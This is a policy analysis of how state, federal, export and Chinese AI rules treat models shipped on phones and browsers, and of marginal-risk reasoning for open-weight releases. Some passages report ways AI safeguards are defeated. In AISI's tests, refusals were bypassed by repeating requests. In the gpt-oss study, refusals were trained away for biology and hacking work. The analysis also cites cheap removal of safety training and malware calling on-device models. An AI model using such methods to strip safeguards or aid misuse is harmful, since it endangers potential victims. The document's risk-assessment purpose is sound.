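The threshold can exclude strong models as well as small ones. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. If developers can advance the frontier below the threshold, a future phone model could be dangerous while still far below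 it.

California's legislators anticipated part of this problem, finding that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. The Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after. But its recommendations are meant to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on "the frontier of artificial intelligence development", so even a lower compute threshold may leave phone models out.

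### New York's abandoned rule on distillation

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) originally covered models that cost more than $100 million in compute and used more than 10^26 operations. It also covered a model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million.

That second rule seems designed for small models with powerful parents, but it would have missed many phone models. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and costs $2.50 an hour. Five million dollars pays for 2 million hours:

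2,000,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 operations

At those prices, the 3-billion-weight model costs about $440,000 to train and the 20-billion-weight model about $2.9 million. Both are below the $5 million threshold.

The answer changes if the developer also has to count the cost of running the parent during distillation, which would add roughly $24 million at the same prices for the 500-billion-weight parent in the EU example. New York's law counted compute "used in the final training run", and a developer could argue that this covered only the small model's own training. The developer could also point out that the law defined distillation as producing a model with "similar or equivalent capabilities" to its parent's, which few phone models have.

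The legislature removed the distillation rule before it could take effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments also dropped the cost thresholds for models, the annual outside audit, and a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban could have stopped a company from shipping a dangerous model covered by the act. The amended law relies on disclosure instead.

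The original act was also clearer about accidental releases. It defined deployment to include making a model "foreseeably available" for copying, and a developer that ships weights to millions of people can often foresee that someone will extract them. It counted the "inadvertent release" of weights as a safety incident if there was evidence that the release had increased the risk of critical harm. An extracted frontier model that appeared on a public website might well have qualified, even if nobody had yet been hurt.

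The amended bill (New York State Senate, 2026) instead copies California's definitions of "deploy" and "frontier model", as well as the phrase "unreleased model weights". Its framework requirement is slightly stricter, since the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. It also gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days.

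New York may settle what "unreleased" means sooner than California. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York's regulators can make rules themselves, while California relies on recommendations to its legislature. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will have this rulemaking power. It could ask developers to report how they protect weights on devices, but it can't lower a compute threshold set by statute.

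Phone makers and app developers that only use someone else's model are outside New York's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists companies that use, deploy, license or host other developers' models among those that are not frontier developers. If Google supplied a frontier model for Samsung's phones, Google would have to publish the report.

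### The proposed federal law

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require large developers to explain how they secure "nonpublic model weights", so the duty would depend on whether the public has the weights rather than on what the developer did. Encrypted weights on a phone would probably be nonpublic until someone extracted and posted them. The developer could then argue that the weights were public and its duty had ended, even though it had never agreed to publish them.

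The bill is clearer about a hosted model that later moves onto devices. A developer would have to reconsider a frontier model's catastrophic risk after significantly changing how it deploys the model, and the bill gives "releasing a model weight" as one example. Moving the model to phones should count as a significant change even if it doesn't count as releasing the weights. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write criteria for such changes, and could mention devices explicitly.

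| Law | Distilled models | Weights the developer must protect | Loss of weights that counts as an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force | No separate rule | "Unreleased" weights | Only if it causes death or injury |
| New York, original 2025 text | Covered above $5 million in compute | Models within the developer's control | Theft, accidental release and similar events, with evidence of increased risk |
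| New York, from January 2027 | No separate rule | "Unreleased" weights | Only if it causes death or injury |
| FRONTIER Act, proposed | No separate rule | "Nonpublic" weights | Any unauthorized access, modification or exfiltration |

The federal bill is stricter about leaks than the state laws, because it counts unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. If Google shipped a frontier model on phones and someone extracted the weights, that would probably qualify.

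The bill is more permissive in another respect. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with a weapon only if that help is "not publicly available". A developer could argue that help from a free open-weight model is publicly available, so its own model adds no catastrophic risk by giving the same help. But the bill also keeps California's narrower exclusion for information from sources other than foundation models. That exclusion would be partly redundant if Congress meant to excuse help from open models too. Congress would do better to resolve this ambiguity before passing the bill.

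As drafted, the FRONTIER Act uses the same 10^26 threshold and would let the Commerce Department raise it but not lower it. The department would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but these are a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers train equally capable models with less compute. Regulators could not respond to the trend Kaplan describes without a new act of Congress.

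### Federal preemption

Preemption is the power of federal law to override state law. The Trump administration has tried to use it against state AI rules, but SB 53 is still in force and Congress has not passed a law to override it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main attempts so far. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement claiming that federal regulation implicitly overrides conflicting state laws.

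The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has this power. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state rewrote the law before any court ruled, so the lawsuits didn't settle the question.

The FRONTIER Act would be a firmer basis for preemption because it would be a statute. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It could therefore block a state from requiring developers to publish test results for their phone models, even though the bill itself doesn't cover those models.

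On November 19, Trahan proposed a different rule, "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. New York could then restore its distillation rule, or California could write one for shipped models. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves her proposal's prospects. Broadband Breakfast points out that someone would still have to decide which state laws are more protective.

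The White House has also obtained voluntary promises. In September 2026, AI companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reported that six companies had agreed to create internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The six include Google, but not Apple or Microsoft. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. None of these steps specifically addresses weights on devices, although the standards could cover them.

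### "Widely available" and "published"

Two older federal terms differ on when a model's weights have left the developer's control. One is "widely available," which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, used in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The executive order that commissioned the report gave weights posted publicly on the internet as an example of wide availability. The NTIA recommended that the government monitor the risks of such models rather than restrict them at that time.

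If anyone can download a model after accepting a license that forbids sharing it, its weights are widely available in the ordinary sense, which depends on who can get the file. The copies of Gemini Nano on Hugging Face are also widely available, whether or not the people who posted them had permission. An encrypted file inside Chrome is harder to classify, because few of the many people who have it can use it.

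Permission also matters in export law. The Export Administration Regulations treat technology and software as "published" when the public can get them without restrictions on sharing them further, and published material is generally exempt from export controls. Ordinary copyright can't count as such a restriction, since a novel in a bookshop is both copyrighted and published. But a license that forbids every recipient to share the file seems to be the kind of restriction the rule covers. The downloadable file is therefore widely available but probably not published, and the same is true of an extracted copy if the developer's restrictions still count.

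In January 2025, the Commerce Department introduced an export control on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with an exception for published weights. A company that put one of these closed models on a phone might have needed a license to send the phone abroad, because doing so would also have exported the weights. Today's phone models would have been far below the threshold. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

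### Filing a model in China

China regulates generative AI mainly as a service to the public, and its filing rules have no compute threshold. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who uses the technology to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. As adopted, the measures make no exception for models that run on the user's device.

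Under that text, an assistant that answers open-ended questions should need the same filing on a phone as on a server. A model that only sorts photos probably wouldn't need one, wherever it runs. The measures also don't cover a company that uses the technology internally without offering it to the public.

Some of the later duties are much easier to meet on a server. Under Article 14, a provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it and correct the model. It must also act against users who break the law with the service, for example by restricting or suspending their access, and keep records. A phone maker can't suspend users whose activity it doesn't see. It could partly address this problem by sending some requests to a server or filtering them on the phone, but that would reduce privacy or reliability.

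Foreign phone makers have turned to Chinese companies for AI features in China. Samsung announced in January 2024 that its Galaxy S24 phones would use Baidu's Ernie model there, and Alibaba's chairman said in February 2025 that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in the country. Using a local company's approved model is an obvious way to reduce the regulatory burden. But these deals are only weak evidence about the rules for on-device models, because phones can also send requests to a partner's servers.

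The Chinese rules can therefore require a government review of an assistant with 3 billion weights, while California's rules do not. But that review mainly covers prohibited content, so passing it provides little evidence about whether an extracted copy could help someone build a weapon.

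## Marginal risk when similar open models already exist

Few of these rules apply to today's phone models, so developers mostly decide for themselves whether to ship one. Their best argument for shipping is often that it would change very little, because anyone can already download a similar model. OpenAI's and Google's safety frameworks and the EU's Code of Practice all allow this reasoning to some extent.

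*Marginal risk* is the risk that a release adds beyond what people could do without it. If a chemistry textbook that explains how to make poisons is free online, a library that buys a copy adds almost no risk of poisoning. The absolute, or total, risk may still be high. Developers measure marginal risk against a *baseline* of existing tools and models, and much of the disagreement is about what belongs in that baseline.

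### The six-step framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for working out how much open-weight models add to a particular kind of misuse. They adapted the steps from threat modeling, a method that computer security specialists use to anticipate attacks:

1. **Identify the threat.** Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources?
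2. **Estimate the existing risk.** How much of this misuse would happen without open models?
3. **Describe the existing defenses.** These include technical measures, such as spam filters, and laws.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** What could people do with the model that they couldn't do before, and would the existing defenses stop them?
5. **Consider new defenses.** How easily could society protect itself against the added risk, perhaps using the same models?
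6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.**

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse, on subjects ranging from scam emails to biological weapons, against these steps. Six were incomplete. Those six may still be right, but by themselves they don't show that open models increased the risk.

Under the framework, marginal risk varies greatly with the kind of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues judged it low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities. Attackers already had good tools for this, there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open models, and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models let people with little skill produce pictures of a specific person, which had been much harder with Photoshop, and users could easily get around any restrictions the developer had added.

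Many of the models in the image example could already run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so Kapoor and colleagues thought that stopping their spread was generally not feasible. They recommended acting against versions tailored to make these images, and against the distribution of the images. Small size can therefore increase a model's marginal risk by making it harder to control after release.

The answer for software vulnerabilities is now out of date. The AI research group Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. The test was research rather than a crime, but it is the sort of evidence that was missing in early 2024. A developer therefore can't assess the marginal risk of hacking once and reuse the answer for every later model.

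Kapoor and colleagues also point out that their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits against the risks. It doesn't cover dangers nobody has thought of yet, either.

### The argument for shipping

For a model inside a phone or browser, the argument has three premises:

1. People can already download a comparable model.
2. Those who want to misuse a model can find the downloadable one and run it.
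3. The shipped model is no better for misuse, even after someone has extracted and retrained it.

If all three are true, shipping the model seems to add little risk.

The first premise is easiest to defend for Gemini Nano 4, because Google publishes the two small Gemma 4 models it comes from, E2B and E4B. Google also publishes a larger Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion weights, that a misuser could choose instead. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the larger model scores 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, while E2B scores 43.4%. On Terminal Bench Hard, which tests difficult command-line tasks, the scores are 36% and 3%. These benchmarks don't test dangerous abilities, but somebody planning a cyberattack would have little reason to choose the phone model.

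Hacking tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provide good evidence for the second premise. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reported results for two large open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards did little to hinder the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused, but AISI got around this by repeating the request a few times. Cost was not much of a barrier either. At advertised prices, one long attempt to break into a simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and about $85 with the hosted Claude models AISI used for comparison.

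The third premise is the hardest to check because it is about specific dangerous skills. General test scores can't rule out that a phone model has inherited a skill such as troubleshooting virology experiments from a hosted parent model.

### Google's use of the argument for Gemma

Google used this reasoning for three generations of Gemma. In *Gemma* (2024), it wrote that the release would have a negligible effect on overall AI risk, given the larger systems already available. It also acknowledged that the release was irreversible and that there was no established way to evaluate the harms of open models. *Gemma 2* (2024) and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) repeated the conclusion, citing the number of larger and more powerful open models.

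The Gemma 4 report no longer includes the sentence about a negligible effect. Google now says it shares these models only when it is confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh foreseeable risks". It doesn't explain the change. The new test is stricter in one way, because the existence of other models no longer seems to be enough on its own. But it is much harder for outsiders to check, because it depends on Google's confidence rather than on whether larger open models exist.

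Google made these statements about Gemma, which people choose to download, rather than about Gemini Nano. The reasoning applies quite well to Nano 4's capabilities, since the models are so similar, but less well to access, because phone owners get Nano without looking for it.

The Gemma reports also show how quickly a large open model's abilities can reach smaller devices. Google found that E2B roughly matches the largest Gemma 3 model with about a tenth of its 27 billion weights. A little over a year after Google called the larger model's effect on risk negligible, a phone could hold a model of about the same ability. That isn't worrying in itself, since the larger model was already public, but it suggests that a developer who publishes a large model today should expect similar abilities on phones fairly soon.

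### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people want to use AI for the same serious crime, and each makes one attempt. All the numbers in this example are invented. With the best open-weight model, 1.00% of them succeed, which is 10 people. A developer then ships a new model that raises the success rate to 1.05%:

1,000 × (1.05% − 1.00%) = 0.5 extra successes

Without any AI, 0.60% would have succeeded. Against that baseline, the same model looks nine times worse:

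1,000 × (1.05% − 0.60%) = 4.5 extra successes

Neither answer is a mistake. The first estimates what this release would change, and the second estimates how much AI has added altogether.

| Baseline | Success rate without the new model | Extra successes per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.60% | 4.5 |
| The technology of 2023 | 0.65% | 4.0 |
| The developer's previous model | 0.90% | 1.5 |
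| The best open-weight model | 1.00% | 0.5 |

A developer who can choose its baseline after seeing the results can therefore make the same model look alarming or harmless. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes marginal risk as a sensible measure in general, but reports that some companies have recently begun to use competitors' models as the baseline.

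The calculation so far assumes that the same 1,000 people try either way. Now suppose that preinstalling the model draws in 50 more, who would otherwise have attempted the crime without AI. Their success rate rises from 0.60% to 1.05%:

50 × (1.05% − 0.60%) ≈ 0.2 extra successes

The total is now about 0.7 instead of 0.5. These 50 people also matter if the shipped model is no better than the best open one. At a success rate of 1.00%, the model would add nothing among the original 1,000 but would still add 0.2 among the 50. Shipping can add some risk even if all three premises are true, because they leave out a fourth assumption, that the same people would misuse AI whether or not the model came with their phone.

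If the phone model were weak and raised the success rate from 0.60% to only 0.61%, the 50 newcomers would add 0.005 successes. This is probably closer to how much today's phone models help with serious crimes.

A small increase in the number of successful attempts matters more for some crimes than for others. One more successful email scam for every 2,000 people who try is a small problem, but one more successful biological attack could be a catastrophe, and describing it as a 5% increase would hide that. For this reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks, because heart attacks kill many more people.

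### How far open models trail closed ones

The size of the baseline depends on how good open models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days they lag behind closed models. For each open-weight model, he looked for the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common scale. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

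The lag has varied without an obvious trend. At release, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, and Kimi K3 95 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag has grown since because no better open model has come out.

Other measurements from 2026 mostly give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found that the lag on its general capability index has averaged four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. For hacking, AISI found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released during most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reached a similar result with the newer GLM-5.3, using another of Epoch's indexes.

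There is good reason to suspect that the shorter figures understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even by accident.

| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General capability, December 3, 2026 | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro); 177 days (Amazon Ergo) |
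| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | About 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 tests | 4 to 6 months (public tests); 8 to 10 months (private tests) |

These lags all compare an open model with closed models that the public can use. Developers may have stronger models that they haven't released, as Raschka notes, so open models could be further behind the best existing model. AISI also warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities. A four-month lag in general capability is therefore only weak evidence about the lag in biology.

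For a phone model, the lag matters mainly when the model inherits from a closed parent a skill that open models don't yet have. Today's phone models are far weaker overall than the best open models, so a developer can usually show that a better model is already available. But if a developer distilled a frontier model's hacking skills into a laptop model, the shipped model might be months ahead of anything downloadable. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, using the best closed models, before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Shipping such a model would shorten that time.

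Models that people can run at home are also improving quickly. An older Epoch AI estimate found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models matching the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open-weight model that fits on Apple's most expensive laptop. The best model's score on one general index rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, although the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. So the baseline for judging a device-shipped model's marginal risk also rises quickly, and a comparison made a year before shipping would be badly out of date.

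### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The best public example of a developer testing the third premise is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it released in 2025. The usual way to estimate harm from open models was to report how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected to this method in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* because refusal rates don't measure what someone could do by retraining the model for misuse.

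They therefore retrained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could. They assumed that someone misusing it would have strong technical skills, good training data and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing, but not the means to build such a model from scratch. First, they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

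Wallace and colleagues trained the biology version to search the web and gave it questions about biology and chemistry, including laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted mistakes. They trained the hacking version on 264 challenges from "capture the flag" competitions, in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. They blocked websites that contained the answers.

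Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both areas. For biology only, they also compared them with those of the leading open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which a misuser could already download.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the other three. It was generally the strongest open model, but it was clearly ahead on only one test, which asked models to troubleshoot procedures that biologists had used themselves and that weren't available online. It was about level with Kimi K2 on practical knowledge that experts rarely write down, slightly ahead of DeepSeek at spotting errors in laboratory procedures, and not clearly different from all three of the other open models on long written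 answers. In outside tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it scored about level with o3 on average and roughly three to five points above DeepSeek.

The extra training barely helped with hacking. The model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. On simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps, every model scored zero without hints. Most failures came from poor general skills, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. A patient attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't.

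Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability beyond what existing open models offered, and that the marginal risk was small. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

The comparison had limitations that could bias its results in opposite directions. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival open models or give them all the same tools, so they probably underestimated the baseline and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. But they may also have underestimated what a misuser could get out of gpt-oss, because their training data was limited and included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and their tools were simple. The tests were mostly harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and several results had margins of error a few percentage points wide.

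The study is fairly strong evidence that gpt-oss didn't make a large difference in 2025, but much weaker evidence about whether it made a small one. It is also of little use for estimating the marginal risk of a new model in December 2026, because both open models and the skills that worry people have changed so much since 2025.

The method would work well for device-shipped models. Retraining a 3-billion-weight model costs far less than retraining gpt-oss-120b, so a developer could afford to retrain the rival open models in the same way. This would remove one of the study's main weaknesses.

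### Small increases that add up

Suppose ten developers in turn release a model that raises misusers' success rate by 5% compared with the best open model at the time. Each can truthfully say that its own model adds little. Together they raise the success rate by 63%:

1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

In the invented example, the 10 successes become about 16. The first release adds 0.5 of a success and the tenth adds about 0.8, so no single release stands out. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a slippery slope. Wallace and colleagues raised the same problem with their own method, warning that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical capability without a clear jump in any one release.

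Measurement error makes the problem worse. If a test can't distinguish scores a few points apart, each of the ten developers might find no detectable difference between its model and the baseline. The increase would then not appear in any of the ten reports, even if every developer reported its results honestly.

A single developer can fairly defend releasing a model by pointing out that its refusal wouldn't stop the other nine. The same argument is a weak defense of a rule that all ten developers follow, because a regulator or an industry agreement could affect all of them at once.

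The *International AI Safety Report* offers the more hopeful reply that society may become more resilient as models improve. Suppose better defenses cut every misuser's success rate by 5% between one release and the next. Ten releases and ten improvements would almost cancel out, leaving about 9.8 successes instead of 16. But with the same defenses and no new releases, there would have been only about 6, so the releases would have offset nearly all of the reduction that the defenses could have brought.

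If open models reach today's best hacking abilities within four to seven months, banks and hospitals have about that long to fix their systems. A large company might manage this, but a small clinic running old software may not. A developer shouldn't count on defenses that the most vulnerable people don't have.

### Reckless rivals and circular comparisons

A baseline of existing models includes ones that nobody should have released. If a careless company publishes a model that helps people make biological weapons, the marginal risk of every similar model falls. The same happens if someone steals a dangerous model and posts it online.

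*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the concept an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. It gives the example of a laboratory that works on dangerous viruses with security so poor that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month. Other laboratories' bad security would not make that risk acceptable.

The analogy to careless laboratories fits AI systems that might cause harm on their own better than it fits a phone model that duplicates a downloadable one. Each laboratory adds its own chance of an accident, so a second one makes a pandemic more likely. But a second copy of an AI model may add almost no risk, because someone who already has one copy to misuse gains little from another.

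Even so, a developer's marginal risk can look small because the total risk is already high. In the comments, the post's author gives the example of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 99.2%. With only two developers it would be 96%, so the third adds just 3.2 percentage points, and each of the three could use this calculation to excuse itself.

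A developer predicting what its release will change has to count every model that misusers can already get, including leaked ones, or the prediction will be wrong. That doesn't mean a rival's recklessness should make an otherwise unacceptable release acceptable. A developer could fairly cite an existing model to show that its own release adds little risk, but it would still have to explain why the remaining risk is worth taking.

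Comparisons can also become circular. Developer A justifies releasing a model by pointing to Developer B's, B then justifies a slightly better one by pointing to A's, and so on. Neither has to defend how far their models have advanced overall. A single company can do the same with its own models, as Google's framework would allow with Gemma and Gemini Nano. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* rejects comparisons between a developer's current and previous open releases for this reason.

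Forbidding a company from ever citing its own models would be too strict, because a chain of comparisons is harmless if it ends with a model that somebody defended without comparing it to another.

Predictions about future releases are more troublesome. Suppose the 1,000 people in the worked example make their attempts evenly over a year, and a rival will publish an equally capable model after four months. By shipping now, the developer adds only about 0.17 successes instead of 0.5, because the increase would have come four months later anyway. The forecast may be accurate, but *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that relying on such forecasts could lead each company to behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to. Developers should probably not lower their estimates of marginal risk because of releases that haven't happened, since their own decisions help determine whether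 those releases happen.

### People who would never have downloaded a model

A model in Android or Chrome reaches even people who don't know where to find open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues mention expertise and the cost of computing as barriers that remain after a developer publishes weights. Preinstallation removes much of both barriers for anyone who uses the model through its normal interface.

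How much preinstalling a model adds to the risk depends on the crime. Someone trying to make a biological weapon needs months of work, materials and a laboratory, and is unlikely to give up because downloading a model takes an afternoon. But a student who wants to humiliate a classmate with a fake image may act on impulse, and having an app that can make one in seconds could easily determine whether they do it. Preinstallation therefore probably adds most to the risk of common, less severe crimes, which safety frameworks for catastrophic risks hardly cover.

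Even for these crimes, the product's refusals and filters could reduce the added risk. The newcomers would use the product with these protections in place, because people who can extract and retrain a model could already have downloaded one. In the worked example, if the protections stopped half of the 50 newcomers from getting any help, the extra 0.2 successes would fall to about 0.1. The protections could stop fewer than half, however, because once one person finds a wording that gets past them, they can share it with people who have no technical skill.

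Malicious software might also benefit from a model shipped on the device. Malware that generates convincing messages to a victim's contacts would normally have to bring a large model with it or send requests to a server, and either might lead to its detection. If the computer already has a capable model that any app can call, the malware doesn't need to do either. A similar open-weight model doesn't provide this advantage because it isn't already on the victim's machine.

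A developer can reduce some of these risks and still release the product, for example by limiting which apps may call the model, or by starting with a small share of devices and looking for new kinds of misuse. These measures wouldn't help if the main danger came from extracted weights.

### Fixed baselines and cumulative limits

One remedy for the accumulation problem is to measure every release against one fixed baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk of a crime without language models, using historical rates, case studies and experts, and then estimates how much the models add. If all ten developers in the earlier example had done this, the tenth would have reported about 10 extra successes instead of 0.8.

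A fixed baseline has a weakness too: it can forbid releases that make no difference. Suppose people can already download a model with a 1.00% success rate, and a company wants to ship a phone model with a rate of 0.80%. Against a baseline of no AI, the phone model appears to add two successes per 1,000 people. But it actually adds almost none, because people serious about misuse would use the better open model. Blocking the phone model would deprive people of a useful product and improve safety very little.

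The baseline also becomes harder to estimate over time. Experts can still reasonably guess what a novice could do with the internet of 2021. In ten years, few people will have tried to learn biology or hacking without AI, and historical records will describe a world with different defenses.

Developers should report a model's risk relative to both current models and a fixed baseline. The first comparison shows whether a particular release matters, and the second shows whether the total risk has become dangerous. If the two results differ greatly, regulators can see that a series of small increases has added up to a large one.

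A cumulative limit would turn that warning into a rule. In the invented example, regulators might bar open models from raising the total above 12 successes per 1,000 people. Starting from 10, three releases that each raised the rate by 5% would bring it to about 11.6. A fourth would bring it to about 12.2, so its developer would have to remove the dangerous capability or keep the model on its own servers. A phone model weaker than the existing open ones would use very little of the allowance, so this rule would avoid the fixed baseline's main problem.

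*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a related "risk budget" that sets acceptable limits on the risk from each component of an AI system. But that budget applies to one system at a time, so ten companies could each stay within it while the total risk kept rising. A shared limit would need somebody to track the total across companies and countries. It would also reward whoever released first, since early releases would use up the permitted risk and later developers would have to stop. Nobody can currently measure the success rate of biological attacks to within a tenth of a percentage point, so a regulator would have to rely on test scores, which have all the problems that Wallace and colleagues describe.

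A less ambitious option is to adjust the level of scrutiny. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts marginal risk as a useful measure, but calls for the most intensive testing, outside audits and continued monitoring when an open model would surpass the best closed models. It also argues that a comparison at release can't determine how much harm will follow, because people may fine-tune the model later. CFG's *Beyond the binary* similarly proposes several tiers of release, with decisions based on demonstrated safety rather than precedent.

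The natural time to reassess the marginal risk of a device-shipped model is at each major update. A developer that justified its first phone model by naming a stronger open model should have to name a comparison for the second too, test both after retraining, and state how many people will receive the model without seeking it out. Google could do this fairly easily for a Nano model with an openly released counterpart, but Apple would first have to find a comparable open model.

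## Capability levels that should rule out local deployment

Comparing a weak model with existing ones can justify shipping it. The comparison is a poor guide once a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, because a small error could then lead to many deaths. One alternative is a ceiling, under which a developer keeps any model above a stated level of dangerous ability on its own servers and never ships it.

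### The argument for a ceiling

The argument has four premises:

1. Above certain capability thresholds, a model is safe to offer to the public only with server-side safeguards.
2. Shipping the model to devices gives up those safeguards.
3. Once outsiders have the weights, nobody can recall them.
4. A developer shouldn't distribute a model that is unsafe without protections it can neither apply nor restore later.

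If all four are true, a developer shouldn't ship any model at those thresholds.

Anthropic's decisions support the first premise. Its older standard, ASL-2, relied on training models to refuse dangerous requests and on protecting the weights from opportunistic thieves. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic moved to ASL-3, which requires defenses against sophisticated non-government attackers. Refusals offer even less protection on a device, because they are cheap to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites one team that spent under $200 on computing to undo the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model, and another that needed about 100 examples. If cost is proportional to model size, doing the same to a 4-billion-weight phone model would cost about $11.

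On the second and third premises, AISI says developers permanently lose server-side safeguards once they publish a model's weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such releases irreversible.

The fourth premise is a value judgment, and some developers would reject it. Google's framework lets the company publish a dangerous model if it thinks the benefits outweigh the risks. But shipping a model instead of hosting it mainly brings privacy, speed and offline use, and few people need those benefits for the capabilities in question. A model on a phone can summarize messages offline without being able to troubleshoot a virus culture, so most users would lose very little from a limit on biological capabilities.

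### Who has proposed one

The clearest proposal for open weights comes from Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts models into three zones. Developers may publish green-zone models in full. They should restrict yellow-zone models, for example by hosting them or giving them only to vetted researchers, and should suspend the release of red-zone models. The red lines cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control.

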